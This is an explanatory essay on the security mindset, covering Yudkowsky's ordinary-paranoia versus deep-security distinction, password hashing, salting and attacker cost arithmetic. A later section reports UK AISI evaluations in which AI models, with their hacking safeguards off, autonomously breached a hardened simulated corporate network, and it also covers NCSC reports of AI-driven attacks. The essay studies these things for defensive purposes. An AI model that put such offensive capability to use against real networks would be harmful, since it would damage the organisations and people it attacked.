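# Security mindset and ordinary paranoia: designing defenses against intelligent adversaries

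## What the distinction is and where it comes from

"Security mindset" is a term from computer security for the habit of looking at a system and asking how someone could make it fail. The habit is useful wherever there is an opponent, whether the system is a login page, a bank card or the front desk of a car dealership. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the term covers two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks, including clever ones, and adding a measure against each. Deep security, which is much harder, means designing a system so that its safety against any attack depends on as few doubtful assumptions as possible. Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about the safety of artificial intelligence, thought the difference mattered because people who have learned ordinary paranoia can mistake it for the whole security mindset and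 trust their systems more than they should.

### Making things fail

The usual starting point is *The Security Mindset*, an essay that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier posted on his blog, Schneier on Security, in March 2008. It opens with an ant farm that Uncle Milton Industries sold without ants. The box held only a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more struck that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

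According to Schneier, engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He blamed the lack of this second habit for weak voting machines, payment cards and medical devices. His everyday example came from a student in a University of Washington course that was trying to teach the habit. The student had picked up a car after a service by giving the attendant a last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but the student wondered who else could collect a car that way.

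Several readers objected in the comments under the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. Pat Cahalan answered that engineers mostly study "unintelligent failure modes": too much sideways load on a building, a flood that changes the soil beneath it, lightning on a power line. Security people deal with failures that somebody causes deliberately. Cahalan also conceded that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice the engineer is often the better person to listen to. The objection corrects Schneier's picture of engineers, but a difference remains in where the failures come from.

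That difference was already familiar in the field. In 1995, *Programming Satan's Computer*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, compared two imaginary machines. Murphy's computer suffers from ordinary mishaps. Satan's computer gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, as does a network controlled by an opponent. The paper dealt with cryptographic protocols, exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that let machines identify each other. Serious flaws in two published protocols had gone unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years.

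Anderson and Needham also describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the cash machines the key to check it. A thief with a card encoder put another customer's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew that customer's money. He didn't have to break the encryption, because the bank had assumed that the PIN and account number on a card belonged together, and nothing on the card linked them. Accidental damage, such as a scratch on the strip, would hardly ever have produced such a working card.

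Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, borrowed the contrast between Murphy's computer, which fails by accident, and Satan's computer, which fails through malice. He told readers to work out how something "can be made to not work". His 2008 essay, "The Security Mindset", makes the same point with an example about mail-order ants.

### Three levels

Yudkowsky's piece is a fictional conversation between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, and Coral, a computer security professional. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it as a follow-up to a piece on AI alignment, though most of it concerns everyday software. Coral sorts people into three levels.

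The happy innocent pictures the system working and does not ask how it might fail. Coral's example is an amateur who invents a cipher called Fast XOR. It repeats a password until it is as long as the file, then combines the two bit by bit with XOR. Applying XOR again with the same password restores the file. Wherever the file contains a run of zeros, the output is the password. When asked what could go wrong, the inventor suggests that the cipher is so strong that a user who loses the password will never see the data again.

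An ordinary paranoid can take the attacker's perspective. This person imagines a way in, estimates how likely anyone is to try it, and blocks it. People at this level vary widely in talent, and Yudkowsky puts Schneier's ants and SmartWater examples here to show how unusual an angle a good paranoid can find on a situation.

Deep security instead means, in Coral's words, "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions". The designer writes down, as Coral suggests, everything that must be true for the system to be safe, and then looks for a design that depends on fewer of these assumptions. Amber proposes the name, describing security mindset as ordinary paranoia plus deep security, and Coral accepts it without much enthusiasm.

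The split is Yudkowsky's own, as he says in the dialogue. Coral maintains that only the middle level is new, since working security professionals already mean both halves when they say "security mindset". Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a 2008 reply to Schneier by the computer scientist Ed Felten, offers decent evidence for this. It describes how companies that did not want replies to their automatic emails often put a made-up sender at donotreply.com in the "From" line, though none of them owned the domain. Someone registered it and began to receive the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

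Felten saw two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought hard about what mail might go to that address and realized that some of it was dangerous, which works for people who are clever enough. Or they could have prevented mail from going to a stranger's domain even though it looked harmless. Felten preferred the second policy because it did not depend on being clever. Yudkowsky's dialogue, written nine years later, quotes the passage as an expression of the deeper half of the distinction.

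The distinction is not standard outside Yudkowsky's readership. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term, and reported that it has no common definition. They divided the mindset into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much the flaws matter in a larger context. These three aspects cover finding and ranking flaws, but not removing the assumptions that make flaws possible. However, the interviewers recruited participants using a minimal description drawn from earlier writing, so the result is weak evidence of how professionals would have described the mindset unprompted.

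### Why an attacker differs from bad luck

Amber's opening question is why security needs methods of its own, given that programmers already try to stop their programs from crashing. Coral answers with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. A kilobyte is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, which is about 10^2408. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer never intended. As a share of all inputs that is

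10^100 / 10^2408 = 10^-2308.

If we fed the program a billion random inputs every second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds, we would test about 4 × 10^26 inputs. Random testing would still have practically no chance of finding the fault, because the probability that any of those inputs would trigger it is less than 1 in 10^2281.

Someone who understands the program does not need to draw inputs at random. There are 10^100 bad inputs, or roughly 2^332, so they might be the ones in which about 960 of the thousand bytes hold exactly the right values and the other 40 or so can hold anything. A random draw will not get all 960 right, but a person who has read the code and worked out which values are needed can type them in.

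A smaller version of this happened on a real machine. *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979), a history of the Unix password system, describes an installation that issued its users random passwords of eight lower-case letters and digits instead of letting them choose their own. Trying every such string on the computers of the day would have taken 112 years. But the pseudorandom number generator that produced the passwords had only 2^15, or 32,768, possible starting values, so it could produce only that many passwords. A well-meaning user who knew this tried them all in about one minute of machine time and recovered every password the system had issued.

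Some engineers still doubt that adversaries pose a special problem. A commenter on Felten's post argued that anyone who works with many processes running at once knows that chance, given a few billion events, is more devious than any human. This is right for a fault that occurs once in a billion events, and such engineers do well to treat accidents as if they were attacks. But the equivalence fails for a fault with odds of 1 in 10^2308, the figure in Coral's arithmetic. An attacker may trigger that fault in an afternoon, while even a few billion billion random events almost certainly would not.

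The danger comes from any process that searches for particular outcomes, because it finds rare states that chance would not. The general name for this is optimization pressure, and it can come from a person, a program or a training run. Malice is incidental, since an automated tester that keeps whichever inputs push a program into unfamiliar code has no ill will and can still reach states the designer never pictured. When Amber concludes that the trouble is having to outwit a cleverer opponent, Coral calls this almost right. But the attacker's intelligence makes no difference if the program has no bad states.

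An attacker's search also needs information to guide it. An attacker who has to guess a truly random 128-bit key, and gets no hint from wrong guesses, can do no better than the random tester. Much of cryptography consists of putting attackers in that position. A billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would cover about one in a trillion of the possible keys.

### The password file

Coral's worked example is the file that a computer uses to check its users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines an attacker trying to read the file and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. The users are then safe as long as nobody finds a way to read the file.

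That assumption has failed in practice, even without an attacker. Morris and Thompson recount that in the early 1960s, one administrator of a shared computer at MIT was editing the password file while another was editing the daily message to users. A design error swapped their temporary files, and for a time every terminal printed the password file when somebody logged in. Backups were a permanent problem, because anyone with access to the magnetic tape could read the passwords off it.

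Amber proposes encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal two things. Coral objects that the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so the key has to be on the machine too. Amber's reasoning would also favor hiding seven keys in seven places, which Amber senses is silly without being able to say why. The extra keys add little protection because the thefts are not independent. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key, and those chances were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But a bug that lets the attacker read the disk directly exposes all seven keys together. If the chance of such a bug is one in a hundred, the chance of losing everything is at least one in a hundred, however many keys there are. The special code that hides the fourth key may well contain that bug.

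The deeper solution is to stop storing the password. A one-way hash is a function H that turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and computing H(p) from a password p is easy, but the only known practical way to recover p from H(p) is to guess passwords and hash each guess. The computer stores H(p) and discards p. At login it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored string. A thief who reads the file learns H(p) but can't log in by typing it, because the computer would hash it again and compare H(H(p)) with H(p).

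With hashing, the design no longer has to assume that nobody can read the password file. Encryption still relied on a form of that assumption, because a machine that decrypts passwords at every login has a state in which it reveals them, and an attacker can search for a way to trigger it. A machine that holds only hashes cannot turn its own file back into passwords. Safety now depends on H being hard to reverse and on the passwords being hard to guess. Coral would still keep the file unreadable, as a second line of defense in case the hash turns out to be broken.

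None of this was new in 2017. Morris and Thompson credit the scheme to a 1968 book by Maurice Wilkes. They wanted a system in which neither the password file nor the password program had to be kept secret, and they advertised the algorithm and invited people to attack it. The weak point was that many passwords were easy to guess. Of 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely, 86 percent were very short or simple, or appeared in dictionaries, lists of names and the like. A five-minute dictionary search found about a third of the passwords.

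Part of Morris and Thompson's answer was the salt, a random number that the computer picks when a user sets a password, stores openly beside the hash, and mixes into the input. For a password p and salt s, the file then holds s and H(p, s). The Unix salt had 12 bits, which gave every password 4,096 possible hashes. A thief could no longer practically hash a whole dictionary in advance and look everyone up in it, and testing one guess against a large collection of passwords took about 4,096 times the work. As Morris and Thompson point out, salt does not make any single password harder to find. Coral slightly overstates its benefit by recommending it in case an easily guessed password has slipped through.

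Hashing still relies on one large assumption, that the server handles the password safely during login. A former security consultant who signs as daozaich, commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue, noted that the password could escape through a fake login page, malicious code on the real one, or a leak from the server's memory. Daozaich proposed removing this assumption too. The user's machine turns the password into a pair of cryptographic keys, the server stores only the public key, and the user proves possession of the private key without sending the password.

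Designers cannot always make this move. IETF's *Password Storage* (2026), a draft internet standard of July 2026, tells email programs and other clients to hash the passwords they keep or put them in a trusted, encrypted store. It allows the second option because a client may have to send the original password to an older server that accepts nothing else, and no one can recover the password from a hash. Such a client has to keep the password in a form it can recover, so the best its designer can do is hide it well.

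### One skill or two

Amber is never quite persuaded. Hashing seems to her to be the same sort of idea as hiding the key, just further along a single scale of cleverness. Coral grants that real categories are fuzzy but thinks two kinds of thinking are involved, and adds that the distinction remains whether people call it qualitative or quantitative.

In the LessWrong comments on the dialogue, John_Maxwell, who had just taken a computer security course, argued for Amber's side. Exam scores in the course had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack should have produced two. Maxwell also doubted that a shortage of deep thinkers explains much bad security. At one company he had worked for, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function on a web page instead of the sanitized one. Searching the code for the standard function would have caught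 the mistake. He thought most organizations lack even ordinary paranoia.

The exam scores settle little, because two overlapping groups can easily produce a single peak and an exam on known flaws may not test for deep security. But the dialogue has no data either, only Coral's impressions of colleagues. One of these concerns websites that require a capital letter, a digit and a symbol in every password. Coral guesses that whoever popularized such rules reasoned differently from whoever thought of measuring entropy, meaning how unpredictable a password is. Maxwell's explanation is that checking for a symbol is easier to program. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, has since forbidden these rules. This shows that Coral was right about passwords, but it doesn't prove that the people behind the two approaches reasoned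 differently.

Whether minds come in two kinds matters for deciding whom to hire and what training can achieve, but we don't need to settle that to tell whether two designs differ. Anyone can check by asking what each design needs to be true. Amber's file is safe only if nobody reads the disk, whereas a hashed file can stay safe even if someone does, provided the passwords are good. This holds even if the person who thought of hashing was only a very good ordinary paranoid.

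Judging designs this way also gives the right answer in a case where a rule of thumb about simplicity would not. Another LessWrong commenter, niconiconi, pointed to Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into shares for several trustees, so that a thief must obtain a set number of shares to rebuild it. This resembles Amber's seven keys, but those were all on one disk, where a single bug could expose them together. If the trustees are separate people using different systems, the thefts are close to independent, and the design replaces trust in any one trustee with the weaker assumption that not too many will fail at once.

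## Deciding how much protection a system needs

By comparing assumptions, a designer can see that a hashed password file is safer than a hidden one, but not whether a safer design is worth the effort. Hashing takes so little effort that the question rarely comes up. Other protections take years of skilled work or force the designer to give up features, and a system that holds nothing of value may not need them. The designer therefore has to estimate who would gain from breaking the system, what resources they would need, how large the worst loss could be, and whether anyone could reverse it.

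### Losses that someone can reverse

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to the dialogue between Amber and Coral, applies the last two of these questions to a startup. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which would fly around countries with poor markets and trade goods at prices set by a machine-learning system. Its leader, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried about people tricking the drones out of money, because he assumes that nobody will program them to give it away. Coral asks whether the drones carry only a limited part of the company's cash each day, and whether the company could reimburse every customer if a whole day's goods disappeared. Coral also asks whether the drones issue paper receipts that staff reconcile by hand every day, so that they would notice a problem in time. Amber answers that the company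 has none of these safeguards.

If the answer had been yes, a successful attack would have cost the company about a day's trade, and it could have paid that and then fixed the flaw. Coral adds that the reimbursement fund must be large enough to cover much more trade than usual. An attacker who finds a way to cheat a drone will repeat the trick as fast as the drone allows, so the company can't estimate its losses on the worst day from an average day's trade. Paper records matter too, because an attacker who controls the software can also falsify the records it keeps.

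Card payments come fairly close to passing Coral's test. A commenter under the dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, used them to question whether lax security is a mistake. The commenter believed that at least some identity thieves know most people's card details, yet nobody in the commenter's circle had heard of anyone losing more than $1,000, and banks can refund the money. (U.S. federal law also caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit-card charges at $50.) Companies treat fraud as a small yearly cost and buy some precautions, though far fewer than security experts would like. A hundredfold rise in fraud would bankrupt them, but the commenter thought that unlikely.

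This is one insider's impression, without loss figures, but the reasoning is sound for ordinary card fraud. A refund moves the loss from the cardholder to a bank or shop, which sees many such cases a year and can budget for them. The commenter went too far in adding that if the experts were right, the world's financial system would be about to collapse. Experts can be right that a flaw exists even if nobody exploits it on a large scale. Someone replied that small holes might unexpectedly grow, and that other people's calm is weak evidence when they have no incentive to worry. How much protection the system needs depends on whether anything could multiply the losses by a hundred. Losses from cards stolen one at a time are fairly predictable in total, but a flaw in software that every bank uses to approve payments could hit all of them in the same week.

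Some losses cannot be reversed. Usually no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, and a stolen medical history cannot be made secret again the way a stolen password can be changed. One organization can face both reversible and irreversible losses. A clinic can restore a lost appointment book from a backup, but the backup does not help if a thief has copied patient notes.

Yudkowsky's character Coral accepts that a lot of software needs little protection, such as products with no internet connection, too few users for one to turn hostile, no money or valuable data to handle, and no way of injuring anyone. For these, Coral says, fixing bugs as they show up is "probably a better use of limited resources." Few products meet all of those conditions today. In a middle case, Coral says, someone building a very simple online system can look up the usual defenses, use standard software that professionals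 have checked, and "not do too horribly" with ordinary paranoia alone. Coral insists on the full security mindset for systems that are new and complicated and must withstand attack, because nobody has worked out standard defenses for them.

Sorting products this way takes some of the skill it is meant to save. Coral mentions software that corrupts a company's data for a month before anyone notices. Such a program could destroy the company without an attacker, and any backups made during that month would also contain corrupted data.

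### The case against treating every flaw as critical

Schneier's essay on the security mindset taught many readers to look for ways to make things fail, but he has also warned against spending money on everything they find. *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) describes a moderator asking a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios. The answers included attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system. Schneier's own nightmare was that "people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios". He describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst outcome and acting as if it were certain. In his view, this leaves out half of the cost-benefit calculation and can support either side of an argument. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant a country might run out of power and fall into anarchy.

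Schneier had already named vivid scenarios like these "movie-plot threats" in a 2005 Wired column, *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*. A defense against one particular plot helps only if the defenders guess the plot correctly. He preferred to spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the attackers do. When the US Department of Homeland Security invited science fiction writers to spend a day inventing terrorist attacks, he called the exercise "embarrassing". He blamed the September 11 attacks on failures of coordination and local control within the FBI, and some luck on the attackers' part, rather than a lack of imagination.

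This criticism applies more strongly to ordinary paranoia than to deep security. A designer can always imagine more attacks, and the most frightening ones may not be the most likely. Schneier's alternative resembles deep security in that both aim to work against attacks nobody listed. But the criticism still applies to deep security, because removing each doubtful assumption costs money, and a designer who removes them all regardless of the stakes isn't weighing costs against benefits either.

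Another of Schneier's essays, from 2009, describes birds at a feeder that fly away at the slightest movement, though he had never seen a predator take one. Their caution may be justified even if the chance of a hawk is very small, because a bird loses only a few seeds by fleeing needlessly but dies if it stays once too often. It's also hard to learn much from the absence of attacks, which could mean that there are no hawks nearby or that the birds are alive because they keep flying away.

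Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, turned this difficulty into a general objection in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). No observation can prove that a system is secure, though an attack can prove that it isn't, so nobody can refute the claim that some measure is necessary for security. If a company skips the measure and suffers no harm, the measure's defenders can always say that the attack hasn't come yet. People therefore add measures in response to new attacks but never get evidence that would justify removing them. Herley concluded that security advice accumulates errors and gives people no systematic way to decide which measures matter most.

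People can justify dropping a security rule by testing a narrow claim about it. NIST banned requirements for digits and symbols in passwords after analyses of stolen password collections showed that these rules helped less than expected and made passwords much harder to remember. This required measuring whether the rules produced passwords that were hard to guess, not proving that sites without them were secure. Claims about a design can be testable in the same way. For example, a single successful thief would refute the claim that "a thief who copies this file cannot log in with what it contains."

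Herley also explained why so many badly protected people come to no harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes attacks such as spam, which cost little more against a million people than against a thousand, from attacks that take fresh effort for each victim. The second kind is profitable only if the attacker can find victims who are worth much more than average, and an outsider often can't tell who they are.

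The sums are simple. Suppose that an attempt costs C, succeeds with probability p, and earns G when it succeeds. An attacker who wants a profit will go ahead only if

p × G > C, or equivalently G > C / p.

Suppose an attempt takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour and succeeds one time in five. For the attacker to profit, the target must be worth more than $500 / 0.2 = $2,500. If only one target in fifty holds anything valuable and the attacker cannot tell which, the valuable one must also cover the cost of attacking the other forty-nine, so it must be worth more than $125,000. Most people and small firms are safe from such an attacker, however poor their defenses.

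This protection depends on the attacker wanting money. A jealous former partner or a foreign intelligence service has a particular victim in mind and may be willing to spend more than a thief could recover. It also depends on C staying high. In 2017, the fraud-prevention commenter could still ask rhetorically whether "the number & power of fraudsters" was going to increase suddenly.

### Whether cheap AI attackers change the sums

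The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has since estimated the cost of one kind of attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute had built. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the models to find. Its designers had also listed likely threats and put the network through an expert security review.

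*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows machines, for the corporate, management and research sides of the business. The defenses included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. Each AI model started on a computer with access to the network but no login for the Windows systems, and had to recover the hash of the chief administrator's password on the research side. Windows accepts proof that a user holds this type of hash, so the hash works much like the password itself, whereas a hash stolen from Coral's password file would not have let the thief in.

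GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

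Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this network. If the true success rate were below 78 percent, a perfect score would occur less than one time in twenty. Progress had also been fast. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a person 20 hours.

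Zorz explains that several conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. No person or AI system was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation. This may have mattered because the test involved stealing a credential. The machines lacked the latest security updates. The biggest problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking in from outside.

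Other conditions made the task harder, or at least different. The network had no real users to deceive and no neglected old equipment, both of which give attackers openings in ordinary companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models also had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The test is good evidence that a model can cross a well-built network once it has a foothold. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can get that foothold, and no evidence about whether it can escape an alert security team.

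If an attack costs $168 and is nearly certain to succeed, the attacker breaks even on a target worth about $168. If only one target in fifty is worth anything, that one has to yield $8,400, compared with $125,000 in the earlier example. Real attackers would have further costs, since they must avoid detection and turn stolen access into money, and the public version of the model has safeguards. But safeguards may only delay attackers. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's controls, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking, and in 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in capability.

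AI also increases the number of possible attackers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that exploited a break-in another model had already made, which saved time and money. A company that repairs only part of the damage from an attack could therefore become cheaper for the next attacker to target.

Attacks on real organizations look less dramatic. On November 24, 2026, a week before AISI published its test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". None of the weaknesses was new, and the attackers mostly combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models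 or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools were fast, thorough and inexpensive, but noisy enough for defenders to spot easily.

These findings are compatible because they concern different attackers and different victims. The NCSC described cheap tools used against organizations that had overlooked something, such as a forgotten key. AISI tested a much stronger model against a network that already followed much of the standard advice. The NCSC also learns mainly about attacks that somebody noticed, so its sample could be missing quiet, skillful intruders. Good ordinary practice looks very worthwhile against the attacks of autumn 2026. It is far less certain that it would stop a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, though a team watching for intruders might make a large difference.

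Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports NCSC chief executive Richard Horne's view that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, even as AI helps defenders fix them faster. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. In the inequality, G stays roughly the same and C falls. People who were safe because nobody would spend ten hours attacking them should no longer count on that, but a refund still limits the damage.

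### A small shop and an irreversible payment system

Designers often compare protections by expected loss, which is the chance of a loss in a given year multiplied by its size. The two examples here are an online shop that takes cards and a payment system that holds $200 million of its customers' money and sends irreversible transfers. In both cases, a specialist redesign would make the worst event ten times less likely. These figures and those below are illustrative.

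| Illustrative figures | Small shop | Irreversible payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single loss | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Chance of it per year | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss per year | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Chance per year after redesign | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected saving per year | $900 | $1.8 million |
| Cost of redesign per year | $50,000 | $1 million |

The shop should not buy the redesign, but it should probably pay for the basics: installing updates promptly, a second login factor and a tested backup. Suppose these cost $1,000 a year, cut the chance of a serious break-in from 5 to 1 percent, and halve the shop's $2,000 annual loss to fraudulent orders. They would save an average of $800 a year on break-ins and $1,000 on fraud.

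If cheap AI attackers made serious break-ins five times as likely, the basics would save the shop $5,000 a year instead of $1,800. The redesign would save $4,500, still far less than it would cost. For the payment system, the saving from a redesign would rise from $1.8 million to $9 million.

The two businesses also differ in whether they could survive a loss, which averages don't show. The shop can recover from a $20,000 loss over the following year or two. If the payment company has only $10 million of its own, one successful theft would bankrupt it and leave its customers unpaid. If the chance of such a theft is 1 percent per year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. At 5 percent per year, it is about 40 percent.

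The payment company has a harder problem because nobody knows whether its 1 percent is right. A rough guess is enough for the shop, which can look at break-ins at thousands of similar shops and would need to expect almost three serious ones a year before the redesign paid for itself. The payment company's redesign pays for itself if the original chance of theft is above about 0.56 percent. Records of past thefts can't reliably show whether the chance for a new system is 0.3 percent or 1 percent, especially when the attack that matters may be one nobody has imagined.

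The company can make that guess matter less by limiting the loss, as Coral wanted the drone company to do. It could keep $4 million in the part of the system that pays out automatically, and require a week's delay and several people's approval to pay out the other $196 million. A theft from the automatic part would cost at most $4 million, which the company could refund from its own money. Even if the chance of such a theft were 10 percent a year, the expected loss would be $400,000 a year. But if the software that makes the automatic payments can also shorten the delay or forge an approval, the worst loss is still $200 million.

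## Writing down why a system is safe and removing assumptions

The payment company can rely on its $4 million cap only if certain facts hold, such as that no code in the automatic part can shorten the week's delay, and somebody has to find and check those facts. In the dialogue that MIRI published, Coral says a system's security rests on a safety story, a chain of factual claims that together imply the system is safe. Coral suggests writing the story down, checking that it includes every assumption about the world, and asking whether one really believes each assumption.

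### The procedure

The first draft of the safety argument can state a hope, such as "Nobody can guess the password of any user with dangerous privileges." Coral accepts this only for brainstorming, because it is only a prediction that the attacker will fail. The designer then has to replace it with the facts that would make the attacker fail.

Asked why the attacker fails, Amber struggles to answer, saying first that the password is too hard to guess, then that it has high enough entropy, and then that it has sufficient entropy. Coral rejects all three answers because "too hard", "enough" and "sufficient" depend on what the designer wants, so somebody could call any amount of entropy sufficient. The claim "at least 50 bits" is different because a password with 30 bits would prove it false.

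Amber also worries that repeatedly asking "why do you believe that?" leads back to the Big Bang. Coral answers that the questioning can stop once the statements describe neutral facts instead of somebody's success or failure. A practical sign of this is that a stranger could check the statement without knowing what the designer hoped for.

Next, the designer puts "I believe" in front of each statement and considers whether they really do believe it. Sometimes they do, and Coral does not want them to make a show of doubt. If they don't, or don't quite, they look for a design that doesn't depend on that statement. Fewer assumptions are usually better, though Coral adds that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

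The payment company's story might start with "the automatic software can't touch the other $196 million." A more factual version, which an engineer can check, is "the keys that authorize payments from the $196 million exist only on two machines with no network connection." Suppose the engineer finds that staff connect those machines to the network once a month to install updates. The company could argue that an hour online does no harm, or it could install the updates without connecting the machines and no longer rely on that assumption.

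Coral introduces this as a "screwy piece of advice that's probably not going to work" and is only guessing that it trains deep security. The dialogue contains no evidence that it does. But the exercise takes little effort, and even a designer who learns nothing from it produces a list that other people can challenge.

### The password example in numbers

Coral's replacement for "too hard to guess" is a pair of statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion tries in total. If a program picks a password at random from N equally likely possibilities, its entropy, or unpredictability, is log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Fifty bits means

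2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 possible passwords.

The statement about a trillion tries still says what an attacker "can" do, so Coral breaks it down further. The system rejects attempts less than one second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. If the one-second limit applies to each connection, then 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, allow

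300,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^11 tries,

and the chance that one of them is right is

7.8 × 10^11 / 1.1 × 10^15 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07 percent.

Now the designer can question each number. Fifty bits is doubtful if users choose their own passwords, and an average can hide the problem. Suppose one user in a hundred picks "password" and everyone else has a random 60-bit password. The entropy of a randomly chosen user's password is then more than 59 bits, yet guessing "password" opens one account in a hundred. The designer needs to believe that no password is more likely than 1 in 2^50. A site can get closer to this by generating the passwords itself, if its generator is good. The Unix passwords in Morris and Thompson's history looked as if they had 41 bits, but a weak generator left them with only 15.

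The figure of 300,000 connections is a guess about how many machines an attacker controls. If the site applies the one-second limit to each account instead of each connection, an attacker can make at most about 2.6 million guesses against one account in a month, however many machines they have. The chance of breaking into that account falls to about 1 in 430 million, and the designer no longer has to assume how many connections an attacker has. However, a stranger can then keep a user locked out by guessing constantly.

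All three statements about the attacker concern the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can guess at home, where no server enforces a delay. At 10^10 guesses a second, which is realistic for a fast hash on graphics cards, trying every 50-bit password takes

1.1 × 10^15 / 10^10 ≈ 1.1 × 10^5 seconds, or about 31 hours,

and on average the thief succeeds in half that time. So the 0.07 percent depended on one more assumption that nobody had written down, which was that the file stays secret. Hashing was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. It does so only if the passwords can withstand guessing at the thief's speed, and 50 bits is too few for a fast hash.

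Designers can slow the thief down by using a slow hash, a function they have deliberately made hard to compute by repeating the work many times or requiring a lot of memory. Suppose each guess takes 100,000 times as much work as before.

| Illustrative attack | Guesses per second | Time to try all 50-bit passwords | Time to try a million common passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page, 300,000 connections | 3 × 10^5 | 119 years | 3 seconds |
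| Stolen file, fast hash | 10^10 | 31 hours | 0.0001 seconds |
| Stolen file, slow hash | 10^5 | 357 years | 10 seconds |

The server does the extra work once per login, but the thief has to do it for every guess. With these figures, guessing passwords from the stolen file is no longer faster than guessing them at the login page. The slow hash has the same effect as adding about 17 bits of entropy to the password, so a random 67-bit password would be as secure with the fast hash. Neither hash protects someone whose password is on the list of a million.

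The designer has also replaced the assumption that the file stays secret with an assumption that the thief's computing power is limited. A thief with a thousand times as much would finish in about four months. The new assumption is still easier to believe than "nobody will ever copy this file", because computing power costs money and the designer can add more work per guess as hardware improves. The story also assumes the salt described earlier. Without salt, someone who stole the fast hashes of a million users could compare each guess with all of them at once, and would expect to find some user's 50-bit password in about a tenth of a second.

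### Why a harmless anomaly can matter

Designers can't question an assumption they haven't noticed, but a working system sometimes reveals one by doing something odd. In his post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten called it a "harmless failure" when an adversary can cause a strange result that does no direct harm, such as Schneier's misdirected ants. He thought designers should prevent these failures anyway, because attackers are surprisingly good at combining several into something dangerous.

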